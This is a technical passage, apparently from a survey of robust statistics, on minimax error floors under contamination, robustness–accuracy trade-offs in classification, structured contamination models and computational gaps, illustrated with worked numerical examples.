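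Substituting the two floors for malicious noise for $\tau$ gives $2\varepsilon$ for fixed classifiers and $\frac32\varepsilon$ for randomized ones. These equal the floors for nasty noise, so no general conversion can have a smaller overhead.

The equivalence fails when the algorithm only has to work on one known distribution. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), Blanc and colleagues construct a class that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a thousandth of the rate. They can make the ratio between the two rates as large as they like. Their algorithm for malicious noise uses contradictory pairs, where the same input appears with both labels, because the adversary must have supplied at least one of the two examples. If an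 efficient algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate $\varepsilon$ without using such pairs, then some efficient algorithm achieves nearly the same accuracy under nasty noise at any rate below $\varepsilon/2$.

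## Do two unavoidable terms make a trade-off?

When a lower bound has one term for complexity and another for the adversary, people often say that learning involves a trade-off between them. This can mean three different things:

- Both costs are unavoidable, so no method gets rid of either term.
- More data can buy more robustness, so a learner with a larger sample can withstand a stronger adversary at the same error.
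- Robustness costs ordinary accuracy, so a method that does well against an adversary must do worse when there is none.

A rate such as $d/n+\varepsilon^2$ proves only that both terms are unavoidable. It gives the error of the best estimator for each $n$ and $\varepsilon$. How the terms combine determines whether extra data can make up for a stronger adversary. Robustness reduces accuracy on uncorrupted data only if no single estimator can be good both with and without corruption, and we can't determine that from the rate alone.

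### What extra data can buy

Suppose we want to estimate the Gaussian mean to within 0.1, with $\sigma=1$ and $d=100$. The error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ or $\varepsilon$, whichever is larger, so ignoring constants, we need $n\ge10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon\le0.1$. If we plot $n$ against $\varepsilon$, the pairs that meet both conditions fill a rectangle with no upper limit on $n$. With 20% contamination, even ten million points are not enough, and we can reach the target only by reducing the contamination.

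The table compares this with a shifted test distribution. The class has VC dimension 100 and contains a perfect classifier, the target robust risk is 0.1, and the Cressie–Read budget is of order $k=2$. All entries ignore constants.

| $n$ | Largest $\varepsilon$, from the maximum of the terms | Largest $\varepsilon$, from the sum of the squared terms | Largest shift budget $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
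| 5,000 | none | none | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.0995 | 100 |

The sum rounds off the corner of the rectangle. Some of this rounding is real, because at $n=10{,}000$ the clean risk is exactly 0.01, which already uses up the allowed squared error. With slightly more data, some contamination becomes tolerable, but the tolerable amount soon reaches a limit. By the exact matching argument, that limit is at most 7.4% for a Huber adversary, whatever the sample size.

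The shift budget has no such ceiling, so in this setting more data does allow more robustness. In the rate of Aigner-Horev and colleagues, the required sample size is proportional to the budget, so twice the data allows twice the budget. For other orders $k$, the largest budget grows like $n^{k-1}$. Doubling the data therefore quadruples the budget at $k=3$ but multiplies it by only about 1.4 at $k=1.5$.

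For perturbed inputs, whether extra data can offset a larger perturbation radius depends on the problem. In Peng and Yang's regression problem, the radius adds a term to the total risk that extra data can't offset. In the Gaussian classification problem of Schmidt and colleagues, the required sample size grows like $r^2\sqrt d$, so doubling the radius $r$ requires four times as much data, as long as the radius stays small compared with the coordinates of the class mean.

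Even for the contaminated Gaussian mean, contamination trades off against sample size near the breakdown point, where corruption reduces the effective sample size. For a squared error of 2, the complexity term requires 50 points without contamination, 250 at 40% contamination and 25,000 at 49.9%. But this trade-off is useful only if an error larger than the standard deviation of a single observation is acceptable.

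### One estimator for clean and corrupted data

Tukey's median attains the rate $d/n+\varepsilon^2$ without using $\varepsilon$. On clean data this becomes $d/n$, the best possible rate, so guarding against contamination that turns out to be absent increases the error by at most a constant factor. Chen and colleagues prove the same for their tournament estimator in sparse regression, estimation of smooth densities, and regression with an unknown low-rank matrix.

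Many other algorithms need the user to supply a contamination level $b$. They guarantee an error of at most $f(b)$ if the true $\varepsilon$ is at most $b$, and nothing otherwise. A high $b$ is safe but gives a poor guarantee on clean data. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, remove this dilemma with a short geometric argument:

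1. Run the algorithm at many levels, starting from the highest it can handle and dividing by 1.1 each time.
2. Around each estimate, draw a ball of radius $f(b)$.
3. Find the lowest level for which its ball and the balls of all higher levels have a point in common, and return such a point.

Let $b^*$ be the lowest level on the list that is at least $\varepsilon$. The balls for $b^*$ and all higher levels contain the truth, so they have a point in common, and the search stops at $b^*$ or lower. The returned point and the truth then both lie in the ball for $b^*$, so they are at most $2f(b^*)$ apart. No method that uses only these estimates can guarantee a factor below 2, and a simpler version that compares the estimates in pairs has a factor of 3. Covering levels from 40% down to 0.1% takes 64 runs.

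The argument requires knowing the function $f$, which is a problem if the variance is also unknown. Suppose a tenth of the observations equal 21 and the rest equal 0. The clean data might be constant at 0, with 10% outliers, or there might be no outliers and a mean of 2.1. For distributions with variance $\sigma^2$, the best error is of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ if we know either $\sigma$ or $\varepsilon$. This error is zero in both cases, because $\sigma$ is zero in the first and $\varepsilon$ is zero in the second. But no estimate can equal both 0 and 2.1. Jain and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that no method can adapt to both unknowns.

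### What the median costs on clean data

Rates ignore constant factors, and there robustness does have a price. To find it for a mean in one dimension, we can use the influence function, which measures how far an estimator moves, per unit share of the data, when a tiny share sits at the point $x$. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, a set of lecture slides, derives it for the common estimators. For the sample average, with the true mean at zero, it is $x$ itself, so a single distant point can have any effect at all. For the median it is

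$$\frac{\mathrm{sign}(x)}{2f(0)}=\pm\sqrt{\frac\pi2}\,\sigma\approx\pm1.25\,\sigma,$$

where $f(0)$ is the height of the Gaussian density at its centre. An outlier a thousand standard deviations away moves the median no more than one that is just to the right of the centre.

In large clean samples, the variance of an estimator is the average square of its influence function, divided by $n$. This gives $\sigma^2/n$ for the sample mean and $(\pi/2)\,\sigma^2/n$ for the median. Since $\pi/2\approx1.57$, the median needs about 57% more clean data than the mean for the same precision.

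Huber looked for something in between in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, his 1964 paper (reprinted in 1992). His estimator is the value $\hat\mu$ at which the deviations $x_i-\hat\mu$ sum to zero after we cut off each one at $\pm k\sigma$. With a very large $k$ this is the average, and as $k$ shrinks to zero it becomes the median. For a given $\varepsilon$, the best cut-off solves

$$\frac1{1-\varepsilon}=2\Phi(k)-1+\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k},$$

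where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The solution is $k=1.95$ for 1% contamination, 1.40 for 5% and 1.14 for 10%. This choice minimizes the largest variance that symmetric contamination can cause in large samples. The table compares the three estimators at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Estimator | Extra clean data needed | Worst variance under symmetric outliers, times $n/\sigma^2$ | Largest shift from one-sided outliers |
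|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0% | unlimited | unlimited |
| Huber, $k=1.14$ | 8% | 1.49 | $0.17\sigma$ |
| Median | 57% | 1.94 | $0.14\sigma$ |

Huber's estimator provides most of the protection with 8% more data. It does not dominate the median, though, because one-sided outliers can move it further, and this shift doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Huber's optimality result doesn't cover such outliers because it assumes symmetric contamination, which cannot shift the estimate on average. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, allow asymmetric contamination and find the estimators with the best combination of bias and variance.

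For very small contamination, Loh's slides give an exact form of the conflict, due to Frank Hampel. Among estimators that solve an equation like Huber's and keep the largest value of the influence function within a given limit, Huber's estimator has the lowest variance on clean Gaussian data, with a cut-off that depends on the limit. Going from the median to a cut-off of $k=1.14$ raises the largest influence from $1.25\sigma$ to $1.53\sigma$ and lowers the extra data needed from 57% to 8%. Within the family of Huber's estimators, reducing either the largest influence or the extra data always increases the other.

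Even this conflict depends on how we measure corruption. Beran's *Robust Location Estimates* finds estimators that are robust to small departures from the model in Hellinger distance and lose nothing on clean data in large samples. But within a Hellinger distance of 0.1, only about 1% of the data can be distant outliers.

### The price of not knowing how much is corrupt

An estimator can do without $\varepsilon$, but anyone who wants to say how accurate the estimate is needs it. With $\sigma=1$ and little contamination, the median lies within about

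$$2.57\left(\frac{1.36}{\sqrt n}+\varepsilon\right)$$

of the true mean with 95% confidence, according to Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*. To turn this into an interval, we have to fill in $\varepsilon$, which the data don't reveal.

Suppose the statistician knows only that $\varepsilon$ is at most 5%. The interval must then contain the mean 95% of the time at every contamination level up to 5%. Luo and Gao prove that the best possible length is of order

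$$\frac1{\sqrt{\log n}}+\frac1{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}},\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad\frac1{\sqrt n}+\varepsilon$$

if we know $\varepsilon$. In the first expression $\varepsilon$ is the true share, so the interval does get shorter when the data are cleaner. But even with perfectly clean data its length is of order $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Halving that takes the fourth power of the sample size, for example $10^{16}$ points instead of 10,000.

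The lower bound is another matching argument. Clean data with mean 0 could also be a mixture of 95% clean data with mean $\mu$ and 5% outliers that make up the difference. The outliers would need the density

$$20\,\varphi(x)-19\,\varphi(x-\mu),$$

which for small positive $\mu$ becomes negative beyond about $x=0.05/\mu$. Past that point, the Gaussian with mean $\mu$ already produces too many observations, and adding outliers can't remove them. But a sample of $n$ points seldom reaches beyond $\sqrt{2\log n}$. If $0.05/\mu$ is larger than that, the excess almost never shows up in the sample, and the interval has to allow for a mean of $\mu$.

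Luo and Gao's own interval also relies on the tails. For a number $t$, they take the point below which a share $2(1-\Phi(t))$ of the sample lies, add $t$ and subtract $2/t$. Outliers can move this point far to the left but only slightly to the right, since at least 95% of the data are genuine. The result is therefore a valid lower limit for the mean. The interval starts at the highest such limit over a range of $t$, and its upper end is found the same way from the right tail.

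With 10,000 clean points, this interval is typically about 1.2 long, while the classical interval for clean data is 0.04 long. With a million points, the lengths are 0.9 and 0.004. The simple matching argument proves only that the length must be at least about 0.02 at that size, so it is still unclear exactly how much extra length is unavoidable at realistic sample sizes.

The extra length also depends on the shape of the clean distribution. For the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|x-\mu|}$, moving the centre by $s$ never changes the density by more than a factor of $e^{s}$. An adversary with 5% contamination can therefore make the data look exactly like clean data whose centre is up to $\log(1/0.95)\approx0.051$ away. When the data are clean and the true centre is 0, an interval that is valid up to 5% contamination must therefore contain both $-0.05$ and $0.05$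 most of the time, even with unlimited data. If we knew that the data were clean, the length would shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, as for the Gaussian.

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (October 2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend the Gaussian result to $d$ dimensions, where $\log(n/d)$ replaces $\log n$. They contrast this with estimation, where not knowing $\varepsilon$ makes essentially no difference. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, find an even sharper contrast in a random network with some corrupt nodes. The probability of a link is as easy to estimate as an ordinary proportion, but they prove that no confidence interval can adapt to an unknown share of corrupt nodes.

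### When the best robust classifier is a different classifier

An adversary who corrupts the training data doesn't change the parameter the statistician is looking for, but one who perturbs test inputs can change the target. The classifier with the highest standard accuracy (accuracy on unmodified inputs) may not have the highest robust accuracy. If different classifiers maximize the two accuracies, no amount of data will produce one that maximizes both.

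*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which this happens. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each Gaussian with mean $ay$ and variance 1, where $a$ is small. With $d=10{,}000$ and $a=0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of the weak features' average is right 99.9% of the time.

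The adversary may change every feature by up to $r=2a=0.06$. This is far too little to flip the strong feature, but enough to move the mean of every weak feature from $ay$ to $-ay$. The averaging classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the adversary.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine the advantages of both. Any classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%.

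The factor of 19 comes from matching attacked examples with clean ones. In 5% of clean examples, the strong feature points to the wrong class and the weak features to the right one. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must usually follow the weak features. In the other 95%, the ordinary examples, the strong feature is right. When the adversary reverses the weak features of an ordinary example, it looks exactly like an unusual clean example from the other class, so the classifier labels it correctly at most a fifth of the time. The ordinary examples it labels correctly under attack therefore make up at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, of the population.

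The theorem covers every classifier and assumes full knowledge of the distribution, so it proves that robustness can require lower ordinary accuracy. The drop here is about five percentage points. Whether other problems have such a trade-off depends on whether the most accurate classifier relies on features that the adversary can reverse.

A trade-off can also arise when the strong feature isn't a noisy copy of the label. Take the two Gaussian classes from the section on perturbed inputs, with a first coordinate of mean $2y$ and 10,000 others of mean $0.03y$, and let $r=0.03$. The adversary can cancel all the weak coordinates, so the best robust classifier ignores them and errs on 2.3% of clean inputs, while the best standard classifier errs on 0.02%. Under attack, the robust classifier errs on 2.4% and the standard one on about 14%. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal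 Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for its model, in which training on perturbed examples reduces standard accuracy by a fixed amount even with infinite data, except in one special case.

### The reply from separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that real images are not like this. They call a distribution $r$-separated if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class then has perfect standard accuracy. It also withstands any perturbation smaller than $r$, because the perturbed input is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other.

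To check the assumption, they measured the smallest distance between training images of different classes in four data sets. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
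| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for the last two sets exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the attack radius, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to these tasks.

The theorem is correct, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they look. The theorem requires all possible inputs to be separated, and the measurements cover only the images in the data sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that closer pairs must be rare because the test sets contain none. A sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would also contain no close pairs. With 10,000 weak features, two random examples almost always differ by a lot in at least one of them. In a sample of ordinary size, the smallest distance between the classes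 would be above 3, which is 50 times the attack radius of 0.06. Yet no classifier for that distribution is both accurate and robust. In high dimensions, a sample can look well separated even though an adversary can make the classes overlap almost completely.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) doesn't require separated classes. It allows any classifier and compares the boundary of the best robust one with that of the best standard one. Within any bounded region, the distance between the boundaries is at most of order $r$ if the standard boundary is smooth and of order $\sqrt r$ if it may have corners. Both labels are almost equally likely close to the standard boundary, so moving it this far lowers standard accuracy by at most order $r^2$ in the smooth case and order $r$ in the case with corners.

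Morris and colleagues assume that the inputs have continuous densities, and that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other as we move away from the boundary. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, not just linear ones as Morris and colleagues describe it, so a more flexible class does not get around it. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues fix a distribution and bound the loss in terms of $r$, with constants that depend on the distribution, so their bound is informative only for small enough $r$. In the example above, the trade-off also fades for small $r$. At $r=0.01$ instead of 0.06, the averaging classifier is right 97.7% of the time under attack. The finite-sample guarantee of Morris and colleagues needs roughly $r^{-2d}$ examples, which is $10^{20}$ for $r=0.1$ in ten dimensions.

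### What trained networks show

Experiments can show what existing methods achieve, but they can't prove that every method faces a trade-off. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' ordinary network classified 93.8% of clean images correctly and none under attack. Their most robust network reached 84.5% on clean images and 48.6% under attack. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on details of the training set. On the house numbers, this raised one robust network from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54% to 62% under attack. Poor generalization therefore explained part of the apparent trade-off, but an ordinary network with dropout was still more accurate on clean images, at 96.7%.

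The gap is still widespread. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust image classifiers, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Across four benchmarks, the robust models were on average between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images. Only two robust models beat their counterpart, each by about 0.4 points. For about half of the models, Bunzel had no published figure for the exact design and used one for a related design. Without those models, the range is 4 to 14 points.

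The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of attacked ones. The network Schmidt and colleagues trained in 2018 reached 87% and 47%. Since both numbers rose, the 2018 network was not at the limit of what is possible, and the gaps Bunzel measured may also shrink with better methods.

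## What the bounds leave out: extra structure, computation and rare harms

Each lower bound holds only for a stated class of problems, adversary and loss, and it ignores limits on computing time. A practical problem can be easier than its bound suggests, because real corruption often has more structure than the worst case. It can also be harder, because computing time is limited or because the harm falls on rare inputs that barely affect the average loss.

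### Outliers that are shifted copies

The error floor for the Gaussian mean relies on an adversary whose outliers follow the positive part of the difference between two Gaussian densities, which is zero on one side of their midpoint. The adversary cannot produce this density if the same Gaussian measurement noise affects every observation, including the outliers, because noisy values have a positive density everywhere.

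*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) studies this case, called mean-shift contamination. Each outlier is drawn from a Gaussian with the same variance as the clean data and an arbitrary mean. The model comes from studies that run thousands of tests at once, for example one per genetic variant. The "outliers" are then the variants with a real effect, and they can make up a quarter of the data.

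To see why the floor disappears, wrap the number line around a circle, so that an observation $X$ lands at the point $e^{i\omega X}$, and average these points. The frequency $\omega$ sets how tightly the line is wound. If the true mean is $\mu$, the average tends to

$$e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}\Big[(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{i\omega\mu}+\varepsilon\,q(\omega)\Big],\qquad |q(\omega)|\le1.$$

The factor in front comes from the noise, whose shape is known, so the statistician can divide it out. The outliers affect only $q$. If two means are $\Delta$ apart, setting $\omega=\pi/\Delta$ puts their clean parts on opposite sides of the circle's centre, $2(1-\varepsilon)$ apart. The outliers can reduce this distance by at most $2\varepsilon$, so with unlimited data any two means can be distinguished for every $\varepsilon$ below $1/2$.

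With limited data, dividing out the noise factor also magnifies the sampling error, from about $1/\sqrt n$ to $e^{\sigma^2\omega^2/2}/\sqrt n$. For small $\varepsilon$, separating the two means takes a frequency of about $2\varepsilon/\Delta$, and the magnified error must stay below order $\varepsilon$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives the rate that Kotekal and Gao prove for between $\sqrt n$ and $n/4$ outliers:

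$$R^*\ \asymp\ \frac{\sigma^2\varepsilon^2}{\log(e\,n\varepsilon^2)}.$$

With fewer outliers, the rate is $\sigma^2/n$, as for clean data. At 10% contamination and $\sigma=1$, ignoring constants, the squared error is 0.0018 with 10,000 points and 0.00098 with a million, compared with a floor of 0.01 for Huber contamination. So the error keeps falling as the sample grows, but very slowly. The gain is larger near the breakdown point. With a million points and 49% contamination, the squared error is of order 0.14, whereas the robustness term for a strong adversary is 1.18.

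How much the extra structure helps depends on the shape of the noise. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sample size depends on how fast the noise factor shrinks as $\omega$ grows. For Gaussian noise, reaching accuracy $\alpha$ takes a number of examples exponential in $(\varepsilon/\alpha)^2$. For Laplace noise in one dimension, about $\varepsilon^2/\alpha^4$ examples are enough, and for uniform noise about $1/\alpha$. But if the noise has a density proportional to $(\sin\pi x/\pi x)^2$, its factor is exactly zero above a certain frequency, and an error floor of order $\varepsilon$ remains. These results all require knowing the shape of the noise exactly, which is a strong assumption for real measurements.

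### Outliers chosen without sight of the inputs

In regression, the lower bound on the error depends on what the adversary knows when it corrupts a response. Suppose the responses are $y=x^\top\beta+z$ with Gaussian inputs $x$, and an adversary who can see the inputs adds $x^\top(\beta'-\beta)$ to half of the responses. Half of the data then fit $\beta$ and the other half fit $\beta'$, and nothing in the data shows which is the true parameter. An oblivious adversary must choose its errors without seeing $x$. If it adds 100 to half of the responses, it does so equally often for large and small $x$, which leaves the slope unchanged.

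This is why, as *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (2020) explains, the error can vanish against oblivious outliers even when they are the majority, whereas against adaptive ones it vanishes only if their share does. The minimax squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2d}{n(1-\varepsilon)^2},$$

once this is small enough. Contamination only multiplies the sample size, as random label noise does in classification. With 90% outliers, a million examples are worth 10,000 clean ones.

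Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, study an adversary between these two. Each response is corrupted with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever its input, but the false response may depend on the input. The inputs themselves are clean. The minimax error, as a distance, is

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac dn}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\log(n\varepsilon^2/d+e)}}\right).$$

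The new estimator disproves an earlier paper's claimed lower bound of $\sigma(\sqrt{d/n}+\varepsilon)$ for this problem. In one dimension, the adversary can hide a shift of order $\varepsilon\sigma$ in the response at any input $x$, which corresponds to an error of $\varepsilon\sigma/|x|$ in the slope. The estimator therefore fits a line using only the large inputs. Of a million standard Gaussian inputs, about 2,700 are more than 3 away from zero. Using only those reduces the error at 10% contamination from about $0.1\sigma$ to $0.04\sigma$, ignoring constants.

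The two-point matching argument is not enough for the lower bound, so the proof uses Fano's method with a packing of regression vectors. At each input, the adversary makes the responses identical for all candidates whose predictions lie within about $2.5\,\varepsilon\sigma$ of each other. Only inputs far out in some direction still help distinguish the candidates. An adversary that can choose which responses to corrupt can concentrate on those inputs, which restores the floor of order $\varepsilon\sigma$.

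### Batches and trusted examples

Data often arrive in batches, one per phone, hospital or user, and most sources are honest. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider batches of $m$ observations from a discrete distribution, where an adversary controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the batches. The best possible total variation error is of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt m$, as *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) reports.

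We can derive the $\sqrt m$ for a coin by treating each batch as a single observation. The number of heads in $m$ tosses of a nearly fair coin has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt m/2$. Changing the probability of heads by $\Delta$ changes the expected number by $m\Delta$, so the total variation distance between the two batch distributions is about $0.8\,\Delta\sqrt m$. The adversary can hide a distance of $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, it can hide a difference of 0.11 in the probability of heads when each source supplies one toss, but only 0.014 when each supplies a hundred. Collecting more batches of the same size does not reduce the difference it can hide.

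Qiao and Valiant's algorithms run in time exponential in either the batch size or the number of possible outcomes. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) gives a method whose error is of order $\varepsilon^{1-1/t}\sqrt{t/m}$ for any whole number $t\ge4$, and its running time is polynomial for each fixed $t$. The method also allows honest sources to differ slightly from one another, which adds an error of the same order as the difference.

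A small trusted sample helps little when contamination is low. For the Gaussian mean, averaging $n_0$ trusted points and ignoring the rest of the data gives a squared error of $\sigma^2d/n_0$. With $d=100$ and 5% contamination, this falls below $\sigma^2\varepsilon^2$ only once $n_0$ exceeds 40,000. With far fewer than $1/\varepsilon^2=400$ trusted points, the lower bound stays at order $\sigma^2\varepsilon^2$, because there are too few to distinguish the two means that the adversary makes indistinguishable in the other data.

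Trusted data are much more useful when most of the sample is corrupt. Peng and Neykov note that, beyond the breakdown point, the natural alternative to a single estimate is a short list of candidates. Suppose 40% of the points cluster around the true mean and another 40% around a fake one ten standard deviations away. One trusted point would almost certainly show which cluster is genuine.

### What fast algorithms can reach

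Many estimators in minimax proofs search over exponentially many candidates. Researchers often use the statistical-query model to study whether a faster method could do as well. In this model, the algorithm submits a function with values between $-1$ and 1. Instead of examples, it receives the function's average over the distribution, with an error of up to $\tau$ that an adversary may choose. The average over $n$ examples is accurate to about $1/\sqrt n$, so a tolerance of $\tau$ corresponds to about $1/\tau^2$ examples. The number of queries is a proxy for running time.

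Gradient descent and most methods based on averages fit the statistical-query model. A lower bound in this model needs no unproved assumption, but it applies only to algorithms that fit the model. Gaussian elimination, for example, solves systems of equations over bits that no statistical-query algorithm can solve efficiently.

The standard example is estimating the mean of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian when only $s$ coordinates of the mean are non-zero. *Robust Sparse Mean Estimation via Sum of Squares* (2022) shows that, with unlimited computation, about $s\log(d/s)/\varepsilon^2$ examples suffice for an error of order $\varepsilon$. But *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) proves that efficient statistical-query algorithms need at least $s^{2-c}$ examples for any constant $c>0$, even under Huber contamination.

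A rough calculation shows where the square comes from. Outliers that move the mean far in some direction also raise the variance in that direction, so one can look for them by checking the variance along every sparse direction.

- Checking all sparse directions by brute force works once the largest sampling error, about $\sqrt{s\log d/n}$, is small. That takes about $s\log d$ examples, but there are far too many directions to check.
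- A fast method can check the entries of the covariance matrix one at a time, each with an error of about $\sqrt{\log d/n}$. The variance along a sparse direction combines up to $s^2$ entries with weights of about $1/s$, so their errors can add up to $s\sqrt{\log d/n}$. Making this small takes about $s^2\log d$ examples.

With $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and $s=100$, and ignoring constants and the dependence on $\varepsilon$, $s\log(d/s)$ is about 900 and $s^2$ is 10,000. A method that ignored sparsity would need on the order of a million samples. When $s$ is above $\sqrt d$, which is 1,000 in this example, $s^2$ exceeds $d$, and sparsity no longer reduces the amount of data these fast methods need.

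This gap arises only when sparsity and contamination are combined. On clean data, keeping only the large coordinates of the sample average is fast and close to optimal, and for means that aren't sparse, fast robust methods nearly match the minimax rate. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (2020) finds the same gap between $s$ and $s^2$ using a different method, a reduction from a variant of the hidden-clique problem that is believed to be hard. This agreement makes the gap less likely to be an artefact of the query model. When the covariance is also unknown, the 2022 paper's bound for errors well below $\sqrt\varepsilon$ involves a tolerance of about $s^{-2}$, which corresponds to roughly $s^4$ examples.

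Results from 2025 and 2026 show that the size of the gap varies widely from problem to problem:

- **No gap.** For Gaussian data with mean-shift contamination, the known methods in high dimensions took time exponential in $d$. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, give one whose running time is polynomial in the dimension and the sample size, with a nearly optimal sample size. It repeatedly discards directions in which the mean has almost no component, and searches by brute force only in the few that remain.
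- **A quadratic gap.** Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, study regression in which the clean responses have no noise at all. In principle $d/(1-\varepsilon)$ examples are enough, but the best known fast methods use $d/(1-\varepsilon)^2$. With $d=100$ and 99% outliers, these are 10,000 and a million. The paper's statistical-query bound is of order $\sqrt d/(1-\varepsilon)^2$ up to logarithms, or 100,000 here. This confirms the square but leaves the dependence on $d$ open.
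- **A gap larger than any polynomial.** In the regression problem with clean inputs and adaptive responses, the optimal estimator has to examine the large inputs in every direction separately. A standard method that minimizes the sum of absolute residuals is fast, but its error levels off at order $\varepsilon\sigma$. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a statistical-query algorithm with error $\alpha\sigma$ needs either exponentially many queries or an effective sample of $d$ to a power proportional to $(\varepsilon/\alpha)^2$.

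In the last case, the error floor disappears with unlimited computation but seems to return when the algorithm must run in polynomial time. Someone who relied only on the minimax rate would expect more data to help, even though no known practical method can use the extra data.

### Bad luck and typical problems

Because risk is an average, two methods with the same risk can differ greatly in how often they incur large losses. *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (Ma, Verchand and Samworth, 2024) replaces the average with a quantile. For a failure probability $\delta$, the minimax quantile is the smallest level $r$ such that some estimator keeps its loss below $r$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ (or comes arbitrarily close to doing so) on every problem in the class.

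Their first example is the mean of a one-dimensional distribution with variance at most $\sigma^2$. The sample average has the best possible worst-case risk, $\sigma^2/n$. Yet for every $\delta$ up to $1/e$ there is a distribution on which, with probability at least $\delta$, its squared error exceeds

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{e\,n\,\delta}.$$

At $\delta=0.001$, that is 368 times the risk. An alternative is to split the data into groups, average each group, and take the median of the averages. With a number of groups that depends on $\delta$, the squared error stays below a constant times $\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)/n$, where $\log(1/\delta)$ is 6.9 for $\delta=0.001$.

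Ma and colleagues adapt the methods of Le Cam and Fano to prove lower bounds on quantiles. In the two-point version, if the total variation distance between the two samples is below $1-2\delta$, every estimator has an error of at least half the gap with probability above $\delta$ on one of the two problems. A smaller $\delta$ allows a larger distance and therefore a larger gap. When an adversary makes the two samples identical, the distance is zero, so the same lower bound applies at every $\delta$ below one half.

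For Huber contamination of data with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate and no further assumption on their shape, the minimax quantile is of order

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac dn+\varepsilon+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n\right),$$

for $\varepsilon$ below $1/300$ and values of $\delta$ that are not exponentially small in $n$. With $\sigma=1$, $d=100$, $n=10{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a failure probability of one in a million, the terms are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0014. The expected loss in this problem is infinite for every estimator, as Bateni and Dalalyan found, so the quantile gives a useful answer where the risk gives none.

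A quantile bound is still set by the worst problem in the class, which may be unlike the one at hand. A local minimax bound takes the supremum only over problems close to a given one. For the probability $p$ that a coin lands heads, the local bound on the squared error is about $p(1-p)/n$ in large samples. This is about 25 times smaller at $p=0.01$ than at $p=0.5$, the worst case.

The floor does not fall in the same way. With 10% contamination, a Huber adversary can make a coin with $p=0.01$ look like one with $p=0.12$, a difference as large as any it can hide around $p=0.5$. For the Gaussian mean, a local bound changes neither term, because every value of the mean is equally hard to estimate. The adversary may be untypical in that problem, however. Accidental outliers, such as misplaced decimal points, are often so far from the other data that they are easy to recognize, and a robust estimator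 then does much better than its guarantee.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

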